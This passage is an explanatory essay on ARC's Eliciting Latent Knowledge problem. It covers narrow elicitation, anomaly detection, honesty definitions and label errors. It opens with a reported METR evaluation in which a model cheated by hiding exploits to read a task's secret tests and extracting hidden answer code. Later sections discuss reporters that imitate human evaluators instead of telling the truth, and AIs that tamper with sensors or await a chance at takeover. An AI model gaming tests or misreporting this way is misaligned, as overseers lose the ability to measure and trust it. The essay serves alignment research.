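These agents are more realistic than the Python robber, but people still have to be able to recognise the cheating. METR's staff and contractors checked every positive case by hand, and METR thinks some underperformance leaves no trace in the record. Such a case would be like a theft that no observer can detect, and someone who has only the record cannot label it correctly.

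METR ran into the problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained.

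METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

This closely parallels the vault example, although METR doesn't make the comparison. The automatic scorer corresponds to the camera, and whether the model did the task corresponds to whether the diamond is still there. Counting cheating as success is like trusting the camera, while counting it as failure is like assuming the diamond is gone whenever someone has tampered with the camera. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

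The parallel isn't perfect, because METR could see much of the cheating, while the owner of the vault can't see the theft. But METR's figures depend on how much cheating it detected, and if it missed some, even 11.3 hours may be too high. "Doing the task" is also less clear-cut than "the diamond is there". In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. An answer copied from that code could be correct, and whether it counts as doing the task depends on what the people who wrote the task wanted to measure.

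## Which cases have a definite answer, and do the others matter?

ARC's narrow standard excludes border cases, such as whether a copied answer counts as doing the task. Christiano and colleagues call ELK under this standard "narrow elicitation" because it requires only clear answers to questions people already understand.

This means the reporter doesn't have to settle what a word means when its definition is ambiguous. If a thief splits the diamond and leaves the larger half, for example, either answer to "is the diamond still in the room?" is acceptable. The reporter also doesn't have to teach people new concepts, such as a principle of physics that nobody has a word for, or mention events that people have no way to ask about. It may attribute such events to chance, which here means everything that people treat as noise.

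A robbery by incomprehensible means is still a clear case, since the owner knows what it means for the diamond to be gone.

ARC's example of a clear case is a robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away with the real one. Its example of an unclear case is a robber who replaces the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, one by one, over many years. There is a diamond on the pedestal the whole time, but by the end it contains none of the original atoms. If the robber has meanwhile reassembled those atoms into a diamond at home, people could reasonably disagree about which diamond belongs to the owner.

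Clear cases also need answers that are far apart. When the question asks for a number, the error has to be large compared with any vagueness in the question. A reporter that outputs 1,010 instead of 1,000 for the number of people in a crowd hasn't clearly failed if nobody can say where the crowd ends.

### Four border cases

Christiano and colleagues discuss four border cases to explain what they want from a reporter.

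Suppose tiny machines have filled Bob's brain. Alice asks him to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because a machine changed the electrical field in one of his neurons. The reporter may call this choice random. People don't expect further explanation for it, and they understand the detailed chemistry of neurons no better than they understand the machines, so ARC treats neural chemistry and the machines alike as causes of the choice. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People explain this by saying that Bob knows the answer and is willing to give it. Something in his brain normally corresponds to that explanation, even if nobody knows how it works. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and makes his neurons produce the word, it is clearly wrong to say that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.

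In the next case, the predictor describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think of solid objects that persist. If someone asks at 7:06 whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the reporter should say "yes", because people use the idea that it is the same chair to explain why it looks practically identical. But if someone secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, it is clearly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That explanation is also wrong if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, although it is then less clear whether to call it the same chair. In the old puzzle of the ship of Theseus, people gradually replace a ship's parts. ARC doesn't much care whether it is still the same ship, but wants the reporter to say that it looks the same because people chose similar parts.

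In the third case, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, but people blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for so many illnesses at once. ARC would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real causes this pattern and "miasma" is people's word for it. If a bioterrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the reporter should not say that miasma was present. ARC holds this view tentatively and would never count a question about miasma as a convincing failure, because the concept is too poor to support clear statements. The concept also leads to false predictions. For example, a host who is told that miasma was present may clear away some rotting rubbish and invite the same sick guests back.

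An AI asked to put a strawberry on a plate might make one from scratch. The reporter doesn't have to say whether the result is really a strawberry, since it isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count. But people can still ask where it came from. The reporter can say in ordinary terms that a strawberry came from a plant, but if the AI built it by a process that nobody understands, the best available answer may be "something beyond your ken happened".

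### Why does it look the same?

Christiano and colleagues ask why something looks the way it does instead of what it is, as in the case of the people on camera. An answer is wrong if it gives the normal causal history when a different one is true. The same question helps with the diamond whose atoms a robber replaces over ten years. It may be unclear whether the owner's diamond is still in the room, but "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is clearly false.

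The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the test from the glider example to the diamond. The owner needs an explanation, π, of how the predictor's computation makes the diamond look safe in cases where it *is* safe, and checks whether π still applies in a new case. If the predictor simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, π no longer applies, because the arrangement wasn't stable.

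ARC suggests defining a robber's action as "not stealing the diamond" if the diamond still appears on camera afterward for the normal reason. Swapping the diamond for a replica fails this test, even if the replica matches it atom for atom. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them. The swap is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement survives it only because the robber took care to reproduce it. The test relies on a definition of "explanation", and ARC doesn't yet have an adequate one, so nobody can run the test in this form.

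### Does a normal history need fewer human concepts?

If the reporter has to put the history into words, it needs at least as many concepts as before. "It's the same chair and nothing has happened to it" contains the concept of a chair and adds the idea of something happening to an object. The normal explanation for "Paris" involves learning, memory and honesty, which are probably harder to find in a predictor than the concept of a diamond. But people can now object to the secret replacement without settling border cases of "chair", such as how much of a chair someone can replace before it becomes a different one.

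The test with π requires less translation. The owner needs the concept of a diamond to choose the clean cases, but π can be expressed entirely in the predictor's terms. However, the test then requires a standard for when two histories count as the same, and the choice of training cases affects that standard.

Suppose that the diamond can look safe for three separate reasons. ARC's proposal calls a set of reasons plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases, where ε is a little more than the share of tampering that might have slipped in. A new case passes only if *every* plausibly good set covers it. Take ε = 0.1% and two training sets with invented numbers:

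| Why the diamond looks safe | Many robbery attempts | Few robbery attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 94.99% | 99.94% |
| The vault stopped a robber | 5% | 0.05% |
| Someone tampered with the sensors | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With many robbery attempts, an explanation that leaves out tampering still accounts for 99.99% of cases, so the test flags tampering. It doesn't flag successful defences, because an explanation without them accounts for only 95%. With few attempts, an explanation without successful defences accounts for 99.95% of cases, so the test flags a vault that stops a robber as well as one that tampers with the camera. Yet stopping a robber keeps the diamond equally safe whether attempts are common or rare. Real explanations also won't divide this neatly into separate reasons.

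ARC suggests the same remedy it proposed for gliders with an unusual origin. The owner uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and looks for the last common cause of their readings. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or the vault stops a robber, that cause is the diamond being in place. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to falsify each reading separately. The test could therefore accept an unusual defence by ignoring whatever happened before the last common cause.

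This remedy may bring back the replica problem, because a single object on the pedestal again accounts for both readings. The owner wants the test to ignore an unusual history when the vault defended the diamond but not when a robber copied it, and "unusual" doesn't distinguish these two cases.

In a podcast interview with Mark Xu of ARC, Filan (2023) raises a similar problem. An AI asked to keep people healthy might invent new drugs, which it never did in training. Xu calls this "the heart of the issue". He hopes the test will treat familiar reasoning about a new situation as normal. For example, a system that learned to add in training still does the same thing when it adds numbers larger than any it has seen.

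Filan replies that if you describe behaviour in general enough terms, an AI that waits for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing throughout. Xu accepts this as an "extremely valid objection". If you describe behaviour very specifically, you get the opposite problem, because a system that has only seen dates before 2024 will be doing something new on 1 January 2024. A person or an algorithm still has to decide which differences matter.

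*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* provides some evidence on how well such tests work today. It tried many kinds of detector that use "quirky" models' internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from training. Some detectors separated the cases well, but only on some tasks.

### Where the strawberry's history ends

The same question applies to the strawberry plant that the strawberry came from, since an AI might have built that from scratch too. The normal answer is that the plant grew from the seed of an earlier plant. Christiano and colleagues think that tracing this ancestry back far enough leads to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. Nobody could build a strawberry plant then, so there is no real doubt about what it was.

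This gives the regress a definite end, but each step has borderline cases. Growers mostly raise strawberries from runners, the shoots by which a plant clones itself. Someone who knew only about seeds would presumably accept that as normal, but might hesitate over a plant grown in a laboratory from a few cells, or one with an edited gene.

The Alignment Research Center later worked out what its causal approach would say about several strawberries. It looks for the usual reason that redness, seeds, flavour and other strawberry properties occur together:

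| What is on the plate | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory imitation that looks and tastes right | Not a strawberry | Someone designed it to produce the right observations |
| An exact atomic replica | Not a strawberry | The properties occur together because of the copying machine |
| A berry from a plant with a synthesised copy of a strawberry genome | Not a strawberry | The genes occur together because someone copied them |
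| A berry that a robot picked in a field | Strawberry | The properties have their usual origin and survived the journey |
| A berry smashed on the way and carefully rebuilt | Not a strawberry | The rebuilding preserved the properties |

The last verdict depends on how people define a strawberry. Ideally, the rebuilt berry would count only if the smashed one would have, which ARC says "is up to us".

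Many people would call the berry with the synthesised genome a strawberry, and some would say the same of the atomic replica. Paul Christiano at first thought that rejecting the replica was a bug, but he now thinks it is right. He points out that if he asked an AI to take him somewhere, he wouldn't want it to kill him and put a perfect copy there.

The comparison works because it is about a particular person. The vault's owner also cares about a particular diamond, so its history is part of their question. History matters less when someone asks what *kind* of thing something is. Manufacturers used to extract insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and since the 1980s they have also made it with genetically modified bacteria. A patient who asks whether a vial contains insulin wants to know what it will do in their body. A test based only on the older product might give a negative result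 because of the insulin's unusual origin.

So asking about history doesn't replace the ordinary concept in every case. But it suits ARC's main concern fairly well, since people looking at a predicted future want to know whether the people in it are the same ones as before and still living their own lives.

### Why clear cases might be enough

Christiano and colleagues hope that narrow elicitation is enough, and they support this by comparing a good future to a diamond that stays safe in its vault. If AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, they can leave the hardest questions about what they want to their future selves. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong, so their safety shouldn't be a borderline question in a world that is going well.

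The argument is incomplete, because people also have to find out that something has gone wrong. Narrow elicitation requires nothing of the reporter in unclear cases, so the reporter might answer "yes, they are alive and well" in those cases. A search over many plans could then favour plans that lead to such cases.

Asking about causal history helps close this gap. People who are clearly alive and well today can become a borderline case only if something happens to them. A reporter's answer that they are living as before would then be clearly false, and narrow elicitation rules out such answers. A slow change may look ordinary on every day, so people would have to ask about the whole period, as with the diamond whose atoms a robber replaces over ten years.

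### Harmless changes and invisible harms

A situation can become unclear without anything having gone wrong. Suppose doctors treat a brain disease by replacing damaged neurons with tiny computers, a few at a time. At some point it may be unclear how much of the patient's thinking is still their own, but the patient might be grateful for every operation. A system that accepts only clear cases would reject this treatment, just as it might reject an unusual but honest defence of the diamond.

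ARC replies in part that people can be cautious without giving up too much. An AI could still use plans that no human understands, as long as the diamond stays on camera for the usual reason. Christiano and colleagues also assume that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, and they would accept a future in which AI mostly waits for people to work out what they want. On these assumptions, the patient might have to wait for the treatment, but people could still approve it later.

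This reply is weaker when waiting is dangerous. If a robber uses a new method, every effective defence may be unusual too, and rejecting them all means losing the diamond. The Alignment Research Center accepts that ELK has to work in situations unlike those in training, so it wants to distinguish a new defence from tampering instead of flagging both.

A harm can also leave every ordinary description true. Christiano and colleagues imagine people breathing slightly different air, which causes no obvious problem but very gradually destroys their judgment. If someone asks whether these people are eating, talking and making their own decisions, the answers will be "yes" and may be correct at the time. Tiny machines that sit in people's neurons without doing much could escape notice for the same reason as the machine that made Bob say 7. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish noise from a clever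 plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues concede this and propose to deal with such harms separately. They suggest handling the air by keeping people in the conditions they are adapted to and changing those conditions slowly, if at all. An AI could follow this rule without knowing why a different atmosphere would be harmful. They regard the problem as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem in itself. They hope to detect deliberate manipulation by comparing many possible futures and noticing when people reach unusual conclusions in only a few of them, but they say much more work is needed to learn whether this is viable. Both proposals go beyond asking the reporter clear questions, so narrow elicitation would be enough only if combined with methods like these.

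## Does the definition of a right answer bring human judgment back in?

Narrow elicitation leaves out unclear cases, but someone has to decide which cases are clear. ARC wants reliable answers in situations where human judgment fails, so it matters where its own set-up relies on that judgment and for what purpose.

### Where people come in

Christiano and colleagues write out the reporter's training as code. In slightly simplified form:

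```
def reporter_loss(human, predictor, reporter):
    before, action, after = dataset.sample()
    question = human.pose_question(before, action, after)
    z = predictor.posterior(before, action, after).sample()
    answer = reporter(question, z)
    return human.loss_for_answer(before, action, after, question, answer)
```

Here `before` and `after` are the footage from before and after the vault acts. The predictor supplies `z`, one version of events to which it assigns a high probability, described in its own variables. A person asks the question, which should be one that people think has an unambiguous answer. A person also scores the reporter's answer, and a good answer gets a loss of zero. The reporter sees `z`, but the person scores the answer using only the footage and the list of actions, which is exactly the information a human simulator uses.

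People also have to judge whether a training method has worked. A solution to ELK must run in about the same time as the original model and do about as well at the original task, and a computer can measure both. It must also meet ARC's standard of honesty, but people have to judge that by deciding whether an answer is unambiguously wrong and whether the model knew it.

### Did the model know?

Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together would be strong evidence that a model knew better. Suppose a robber puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the reporter says it is still in the room.

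| ARC's criterion | In the faked-video theft |
|---|---|
| The question is clearly about something in the real world | It is about a stone and a room |
| The two possible answers are very different | "Yes" and "no" |
| The thing has visible effects that people roughly understand | A diamond on the pedestal normally shows up on camera |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words | It can predict how people would describe a theft |
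| The best output for the model's task depends on the thing | The footage normally depends on where the diamond is |
| Something in the model's computation tracks the thing and improves its performance | Presumably, though someone would have to check |
| In this case, the model's output does much better than it would if the other answer were right | No |

The last row is surprising, because this theft is the standard example of latent knowledge. The predictor correctly predicts footage of a diamond, but the footage would have been the same if the robber had put up the screen and fled without the diamond. The prediction would therefore have been just as accurate in a world where "yes" was the right answer.

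The theft does meet the last criterion if the question is whether there is a screen in front of the camera. Without the screen, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the prediction would have been badly wrong. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* focuses mainly on this question. It mostly ignores the task of asking the predictor questions in natural language, which it describes as harder than all the rest of the problem and not very central.

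ARC doesn't treat the seven criteria as necessary conditions, so a model can know that the diamond is gone without meeting all of them. A builder may also argue that a model that meets them all doesn't really know. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition until somebody solves the problem. Until then, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment", which they admit is unsatisfying.

*two challenges for elk* describes models whose beliefs would be hard to identify. A model may represent beliefs it doesn't hold, such as those of the thief, or those a security guard or some other observer would have. If one of these imagined observers nearly always agrees with the model in training, a reporter could learn to report the observer's beliefs instead. Or the model's opinions might be spread over several sub-agents, as the US Senate's are over its members. The essay suggests that asking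 Joe Manchin, a senator whose vote was often decisive at the time, might be a good way to find out what the Senate believes, but that this might stop working after the next election. In such cases people would have to decide which representations count as the model's beliefs before they could say whether its reporter was honest.

### Fixing a meaning and supplying evidence

People in this set-up decide what "diamond" means, for example that a glass replica doesn't count, and they also provide evidence of where the diamond is. Relying on them for evidence recreates the problem that ELK was meant to solve, because a robber can fake what they see, but relying on them for the meaning doesn't. The owner's belief about the pedestal is false because the screen changes what the owner believes without changing what the owner means by "diamond".

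The astronomers who predicted Neptune had decided what they were looking for, but that didn't make them right about where it was. They inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. When Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846, he corrected the calculated position by one degree. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use Neptune as an example of something that people knew about before they could observe it.

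People give every question in a human language its meaning, and a reporter that used "diamond" in some other sense wouldn't be answering the owner's question. So it isn't a good objection to ELK that people define its terms.

The two jobs are much harder to separate when a reporter learns the meaning from labelled examples. If someone watches footage and labels it "yes", the label shows both that this situation counts as the diamond being in the room and that a person who saw the footage believed it was there. This ambiguity remains even if the labeller knows more than the camera shows, because the reporter can imitate a better-informed observer, as it could with the trusted operator's labels.

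Friedl and colleagues do separate the two jobs in their formal definition of honesty. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the model considers no other value more probable:

P(Y = y given what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ given what the model observes), for every other value y′

The probabilities are the predictor's own, so the right answer doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. If the predictor assigns a 2% probability to the diamond being in the room, the honest answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" is "no".

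They then consider an evaluator who is always right during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. They prove that a training method that doesn't select among equally capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator. They conclude that feedback based only on the agent's behavior can't guarantee honesty. The result doesn't rule out ARC's penalties, which depend on the reporter's internal computation.

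The definition works because Friedl and colleagues assume that the model uses the same variables as the real environment and that every question names one of them. Each question's meaning is therefore settled before training starts. They acknowledge that without this assumption even defining ELK may be difficult, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the model.

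### Four definitions of the right answer

A definition of the right answer could rely on people to different degrees. Suppose one robber takes the diamond and fools the camera with a screen. Another uses an army of tiny machines that replace the diamond with a fake and falsify every sensor reading. The diamond is gone in both cases, but four possible definitions give different results:

| The right answer is | After the screen | After the tiny machines |
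|---|---|---|
| what a person would say on seeing the video | Yes | Yes |
| what a person would say with more sensors | No | Yes |
| what a person would say after full information and reflection | No | No |
| what follows from the best match between the predictor's model and the person's | No | No |

The definition based on the video takes little effort to apply and gives correct answers on the easy set, and the viewer knows what a diamond is. But after either theft, the definition makes "yes" the right answer, so a human simulator would count as a perfect reporter.

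Asking what the vault's operator would say doesn't always help. Suppose the plan exploits physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human operator who carried out such a plan would probably have hit on it by chance, and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching. The most likely explanation might even be that a more intelligent AI had assassinated the operator and was making the decisions.

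### More sensors, real and hypothetical

A scale under the pedestal would expose the robber with the screen. Developers could go further and hide some sensors from the predictor, then show those sensors' readings to the people who label the cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses several ideas of this kind from readers of its report. The Center worries that the reporter would become a better human simulator, one that predicts every sensor's reading and says what a person would conclude from all of them. The AI might notice the hidden sensors or guess where they are from what the developers did in the past. Even if it wasn't sure a sensor existed, it could predict a reading and imagine showing it to a person.

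Another proposal is to install sensors at random and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. Developers could then use the model to predict readings from sensors they never installed. But a good predictor may have information that no such sensor exists, so it may treat a description of one only as evidence that something odd is going on.

It is also unclear what a hypothetical sensor "would have shown". If a robber searches the room for sensors and tampers with all of them, he would have found this one too, so a false reading may be the correct prediction. To give the reading people want, the predictor would have to model a sensor that appears from nowhere and a robber who doesn't react to it, which never happens in training. Developers could describe an imaginary sensor that detects the diamond itself, but the predictor would then need the concept the developers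 are trying to find.

With the tiny machines, perhaps no sensor would be enough. In ARC's example, when someone breaks a fake egg, the machines simulate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly make a yolk.

People could also run experiments after the robbery, perhaps with an AI's help. But an AI that designs an experiment to reveal tampering might produce the evidence by tampering with the sensors itself. The experiment would then give the same alarming result even if no one had tampered with the sensors beforehand.

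ARC considers treating a situation as suspicious only if a *short* series of actions makes something look wrong. In an adapted version of its example, creating false evidence of tampering in an honest vault takes 200 steps. If an AI spends 10N + 100 steps on real tampering, revealing it takes N steps. Tampering that took 200 steps can be revealed in 10, but tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300 to reveal. That is more than the 200 steps needed to create false evidence in the honest vault, so the vault with the most thorough tampering looks safer than the honest one.

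### A fully informed person

The full-information definition is the closest to ARC's own standard, which refers to someone who understands what is happening. It gives the right answer even in the tiny machines example. If the information is true, the person contributes only the meaning of the question, so this definition doesn't recreate the original problem.

The definition is much less useful for training, because somebody has to give the owner the information. Somebody who tells the owner that the diamond is in a robber's pack has already translated the predictor's state into human concepts. If the owner sees the untranslated state instead, they have to learn the predictor's ontology, and may come to mean something different by "diamond". An AI that helped the owner learn could also influence the verdict. Christiano and colleagues think a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to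 make a person uncertain about almost anything.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model on a range of evaluation standards, from less to more reliable, instead of a single one. When the model is deployed, the developers, who have no "ideal" evaluator, rely on the model's latent knowledge of what one would want.

Using a range of evaluators in training could help if the model learns that a better evaluator is one who gets closer to the truth. But if those evaluators have one, two and five cameras, the model might extend the series to an evaluator with a hundred, who would still be wrong about the tiny machines. The range provides more evidence of what the developers want, but that evidence can be ambiguous in the same way as a single set of labels.

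### The best match between two models

The last definition relies on ARC's sketch of direct translation, from the predictor's state to reality and then to the person's variables, rather than on what anyone would say. The answer after the theft therefore depends on the predictor's 2%, however convincing the video is.

The best match must do more than reproduce people's predictions, because a match that only does that can favour the human simulator, as ARC's objection to de Blanc's method shows. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent with what people expect. For example, people expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor's own variables are related that way, perhaps through a strong connection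 between two neurons, whereas a human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent.

One version of this idea treats the match as a hypothesis, H. According to H, the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same reality, and the reporter correctly matches the parts of their models. Developers would find the reason for the reporter's consistency and update the odds of H:

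odds afterwards = odds before × P(this reason given H) / P(this reason for a random reporter)

Suppose the odds of H start at one to a million. If the reason is ten million times as likely under H as it is for a random reporter, the odds rise to ten to one in favour. For a human simulator, the search for a consistent story already explains the consistency, so the consistency provides little or no support for H. However, nobody had a precise definition of a "reason", and Christiano and colleagues call the approach "pretty vague".

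Matching may also require some interpretation. *two challenges for elk* points out that a model probably doesn't represent everything it knows explicitly, so a reporter has to infer some of it, as a film viewer infers that a few hours have passed between two scenes. A bad reporter could go too far and guess, like a student writing a book report on a novel without having read some of the chapters. We can usually tell interpretation from guesswork in a book report, but it isn't obvious how to do so in a network that nobody understands. People would therefore still have to judge what counts as a fair reading of the model, even if they no longer had to judge where the diamond was.

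### One repeated mistake

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. As an invented example, suppose people always mistake a certain glass replica for a diamond in dim light, and so mislabel 20 of 100,000 training cases. Only a human simulator copies the mistake, so these 20 cases favour it if nothing else separates the two reporters. Random labelling errors don't favour either reporter, because neither can predict them.

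Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if an evaluator's mistakes during training are learnable, every agent that always gets the best feedback it can from the evaluator is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised this problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, where a person called User2 labels training cases by pressing a button. The developers want the AI to learn about the thing User2 is pointing at, but the labels also depend on User2. Yudkowsky expects trouble with sufficiently powerful AI because the best classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2". Christiano and colleagues read him as tentatively optimistic about the machine learning of the time.

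They consider label errors a less fundamental obstacle than the choice between two reporters that fit perfect data. If developers found a penalty that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would also work with a few mistakes in the labels. Suppose the penalty gives the direct translator an advantage of 0.001 in the total loss. The 20 mistakes give the human simulator an advantage of 20/100,000 = 0.0002, so the direct translator still has the lower loss. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about agents that optimise the evaluator's feedback alone.

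The acceptable error rate also depends on how many examples the reporter needs. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a reporter learns from 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, since the data will then probably contain no errors. For a billion examples, they suggest a rate of about one in a billion. The rate would have to be somewhat lower to make error-free data likely. If errors are independent, a billion labels have only a 37% chance of containing no mistakes at a rate of one in a billion, and about a 90% chance at one in ten billion.

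They think one in a billion may be achievable with realistic levels of care, and they suggest several ways to make it easier:

- Penalise an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is better. This wouldn't catch a reporter that gave a safe diamond a 10% chance of being in the room, since that isn't clearly wrong. In the code above, the reporter instead answers about a single version of events, in which the diamond is either there or not. Developers can estimate a probability by asking about many versions.
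- Train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, and leave the case out if the person becomes unsure. Enough confident labels have to remain, so the critic mustn't be able to make people doubt everything.
- Make the reporter learn from fewer examples. The developers have to be careful how they do this, because sharing parameters with the predictor might give the reporter a ready-made model of human beliefs. ARC also expects the hardest cases to need a lot of data.
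- Look for the few labels that have an unusually large influence on cases where the two reporters disagree, then check them again or discard them. Developers then wouldn't have to be extremely careful with every one of a billion labels.

### Refuting a proposal and certifying one

ARC defends its informal standard by arguing that nobody needs an exact definition of knowledge yet. Christiano and colleagues say that existing approaches "just unambiguously fail", and that it would be significant progress if people could even argue about whether a model really knew. They compare leaving a counterexample vague to the way a mathematician leaves a proof informal when expecting to be able to formalise it. If they try to make the counterexample precise and can't, they take this as a sign that they relied too much on intuition.

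The theft with the screen supports this defence. The case doesn't meet the last of ARC's criteria, yet hardly anyone would conclude that the predictor was ignorant of the theft. That judgment seems more secure than any definition we might derive it from, and a training method that allows the reporter to say "yes" has clearly failed.

One can object that such a standard can only refute a proposal, not certify it. A method that survives every counterexample has been shown to work only in the cases people have thought of and could judge, while ELK is supposed to work in cases they can't judge. ARC doesn't claim otherwise, since its game is meant to produce a method that appears to work on paper and is ready for testing in practice.

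Cryptographers also trust ciphers that have survived years of attacks, often without a proof that they are secure. An attacker who breaks a cipher can read the message, which leaves little doubt that the attack worked. But a reporter could give a wrong answer that looks right to everyone who examines it, including the people searching for counterexamples.

A formal definition would help with this. Friedl and colleagues argue that the field has lacked a precise framework for describing ELK. With theirs, one could in principle prove that a reporter was honest, but only where the model and the people asking already share variables, so the proof wouldn't cover ontology mismatch.

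The objection matters if a method survives and the owner of the vault has to decide whether to rely on it, but it doesn't weaken ARC's case against the methods ARC has already rejected. A debate about whether the predictor "really knew" would be progress for researchers, but the owner still wouldn't know whether to believe the reporter.

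## Must a translator of plain factual concepts also know what people value?

ELK is meant to keep facts and values apart. The reporter reports where the diamond is, and people decide whether they like the plan. The reporter therefore has to learn human concepts but not human values, which would be much harder to teach. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a write-up from February 2022, argues that this separation probably fails when a reporter has to apply a concept to situations very unlike its training examples.

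### What a trustworthy reporter would have to do

The argument is about what would follow if somebody had solved the problem. It starts with a question, such as "is the diamond in the vault at the end?", that has a true yes-or-no answer in every case in some set C. People can answer the question perfectly in an easy subset, E, and can tell whether a case belongs to E. For example, E might contain only plans that use a single actuator.

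A reporter is *conservative* if it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". The definition allows the opposite mistake because rejecting a good plan is less dangerous than approving a theft. A reporter is *helpful* relative to E if it answers "yes" to at least one case outside E.

A reporter can easily be conservative by always answering "no", or helpful by always answering "yes". To be both, it has to be right about at least one case that people couldn't label.

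The reporter works from a record of the predictor's intermediate values. A predictor does *useful computation* if some simple function of this record is both conservative and helpful. For example, the function might average neurons 137 and 199 and answer "yes" if they were active at the end. The term "simple" is left undefined because the argument doesn't depend on it. An automated ontology identifier is any method that, given correct labels from E and a predictor that does useful computation, always finds a conservative and helpful reporter.

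### How twenty labels could answer a hundred questions

Suppose there are 100 possible plans for the vault, and 60 of them keep the diamond safe. People can judge 20 of the plans, 12 of which are safe.

The identifier finds a reporter that answers "yes" to 5 plans outside the easy set. Because the reporter is conservative, all 5 answers must be correct, so the developers can add them to the labelled cases. They then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and run the identifier again with the larger set:

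| Stage | New "yes" answers | Plans with known answers | Plans known to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 20 | 12 |
| First reporter | 5 | 25 | 17 |
| Second reporter | 8 | 33 | 25 |
| Later reporters | 35 | 68 | 60 |

The developers keep all the reporters and accept a plan if any reporter answers "yes". At the end they accept all 60 safe plans and reject the 40 unsafe ones. This is a fixed point, meaning another round would change nothing.

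The proven result is modest. If the process reaches a fixed point, and if developers can find a predictor that does useful computation for every easy set smaller than C, then the combined reporter is right in every case. Strictly, the second condition is too strong. After the last round in the example, only unsafe plans are left, so no conservative reporter could answer "yes" to any of them. But it is enough to assume that developers can find a suitable predictor as long as a safe plan remains.

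The write-up doesn't prove that the process reaches the fixed point. One commenter describes how it could go on forever and achieve very little. In the write-up's other example, people want to know whether Hungarian essays are about astrology. Suppose they can label only essays below a certain length. A reporter could handle an essay that is one character too long by removing a space from the end. The next reporter could remove two spaces, and so on. Every round adds new cases, but no round helps with an essay that is long because it contains more words. The authors accept this objection and suggest requiring each reporter to solve some share of the remaining cases. If each one solved 10%, 44 rounds would cover 99% of them.

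The authors think no method could meet both requirements using only a finite set of easy examples, and they suspect that somewhat weaker requirements would lead to the same trouble. They acknowledge that they have no formal impossibility result and that either half of their argument could be mistaken. Even if they are right, people could still study a network piece by piece and find where it represents the diamond, but the authors doubt that anyone can automate this.

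### The mirror-image dog

Their doubt comes from how people extend concepts to new situations. One author attended a paragliding event where the organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could have classified this pilot in several sensible ways, and chose one that suited their goals.

Constantin (2015), in *What’s a good ontology?*, had made a more general version of this point: an ontology can be good only relative to someone's values. In Constantin's account, a person evaluates a situation by adding up the value of the concepts it brings to mind:

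value of a situation = the sum of V(N) × f(N) over every concept N

Here V(N) is how good or bad the concept N is, and f(N) is how strongly the situation activates it. Standing a few yards from a lion activates "tan", "lion" and "danger". Someone who had the concept "tan" but not "lion" or "danger" would value this situation about as much as standing near a sand dune, because their ontology leaves out the distinction that matters most for their purposes.

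If people extend concepts to suit their purposes, a reporter seems to need to know those purposes to extend a concept as people would. But its training data contained only factual answers, so the authors ask where it could have learned those purposes.

They give the example of a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Many of the molecules in living things differ from their mirror images, as a left glove differs from a right one, and an animal can digest only the versions that fit its own chemistry. The dog's organs all work, but it starves because no food on Earth can nourish it. If its owner has never heard of this property of molecules, even an autopsy will seem to show a healthy animal.

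Nobody would mind if the robot turned the diamond into its mirror image. A reporter should therefore still label a mirror-image diamond "the diamond", but it should not readily label a mirror-image dog "healthy". Both labels should still apply after someone has moved or rotated the dog or the diamond. The authors think a system could draw these distinctions only if it knew what people value in dogs and in diamonds.

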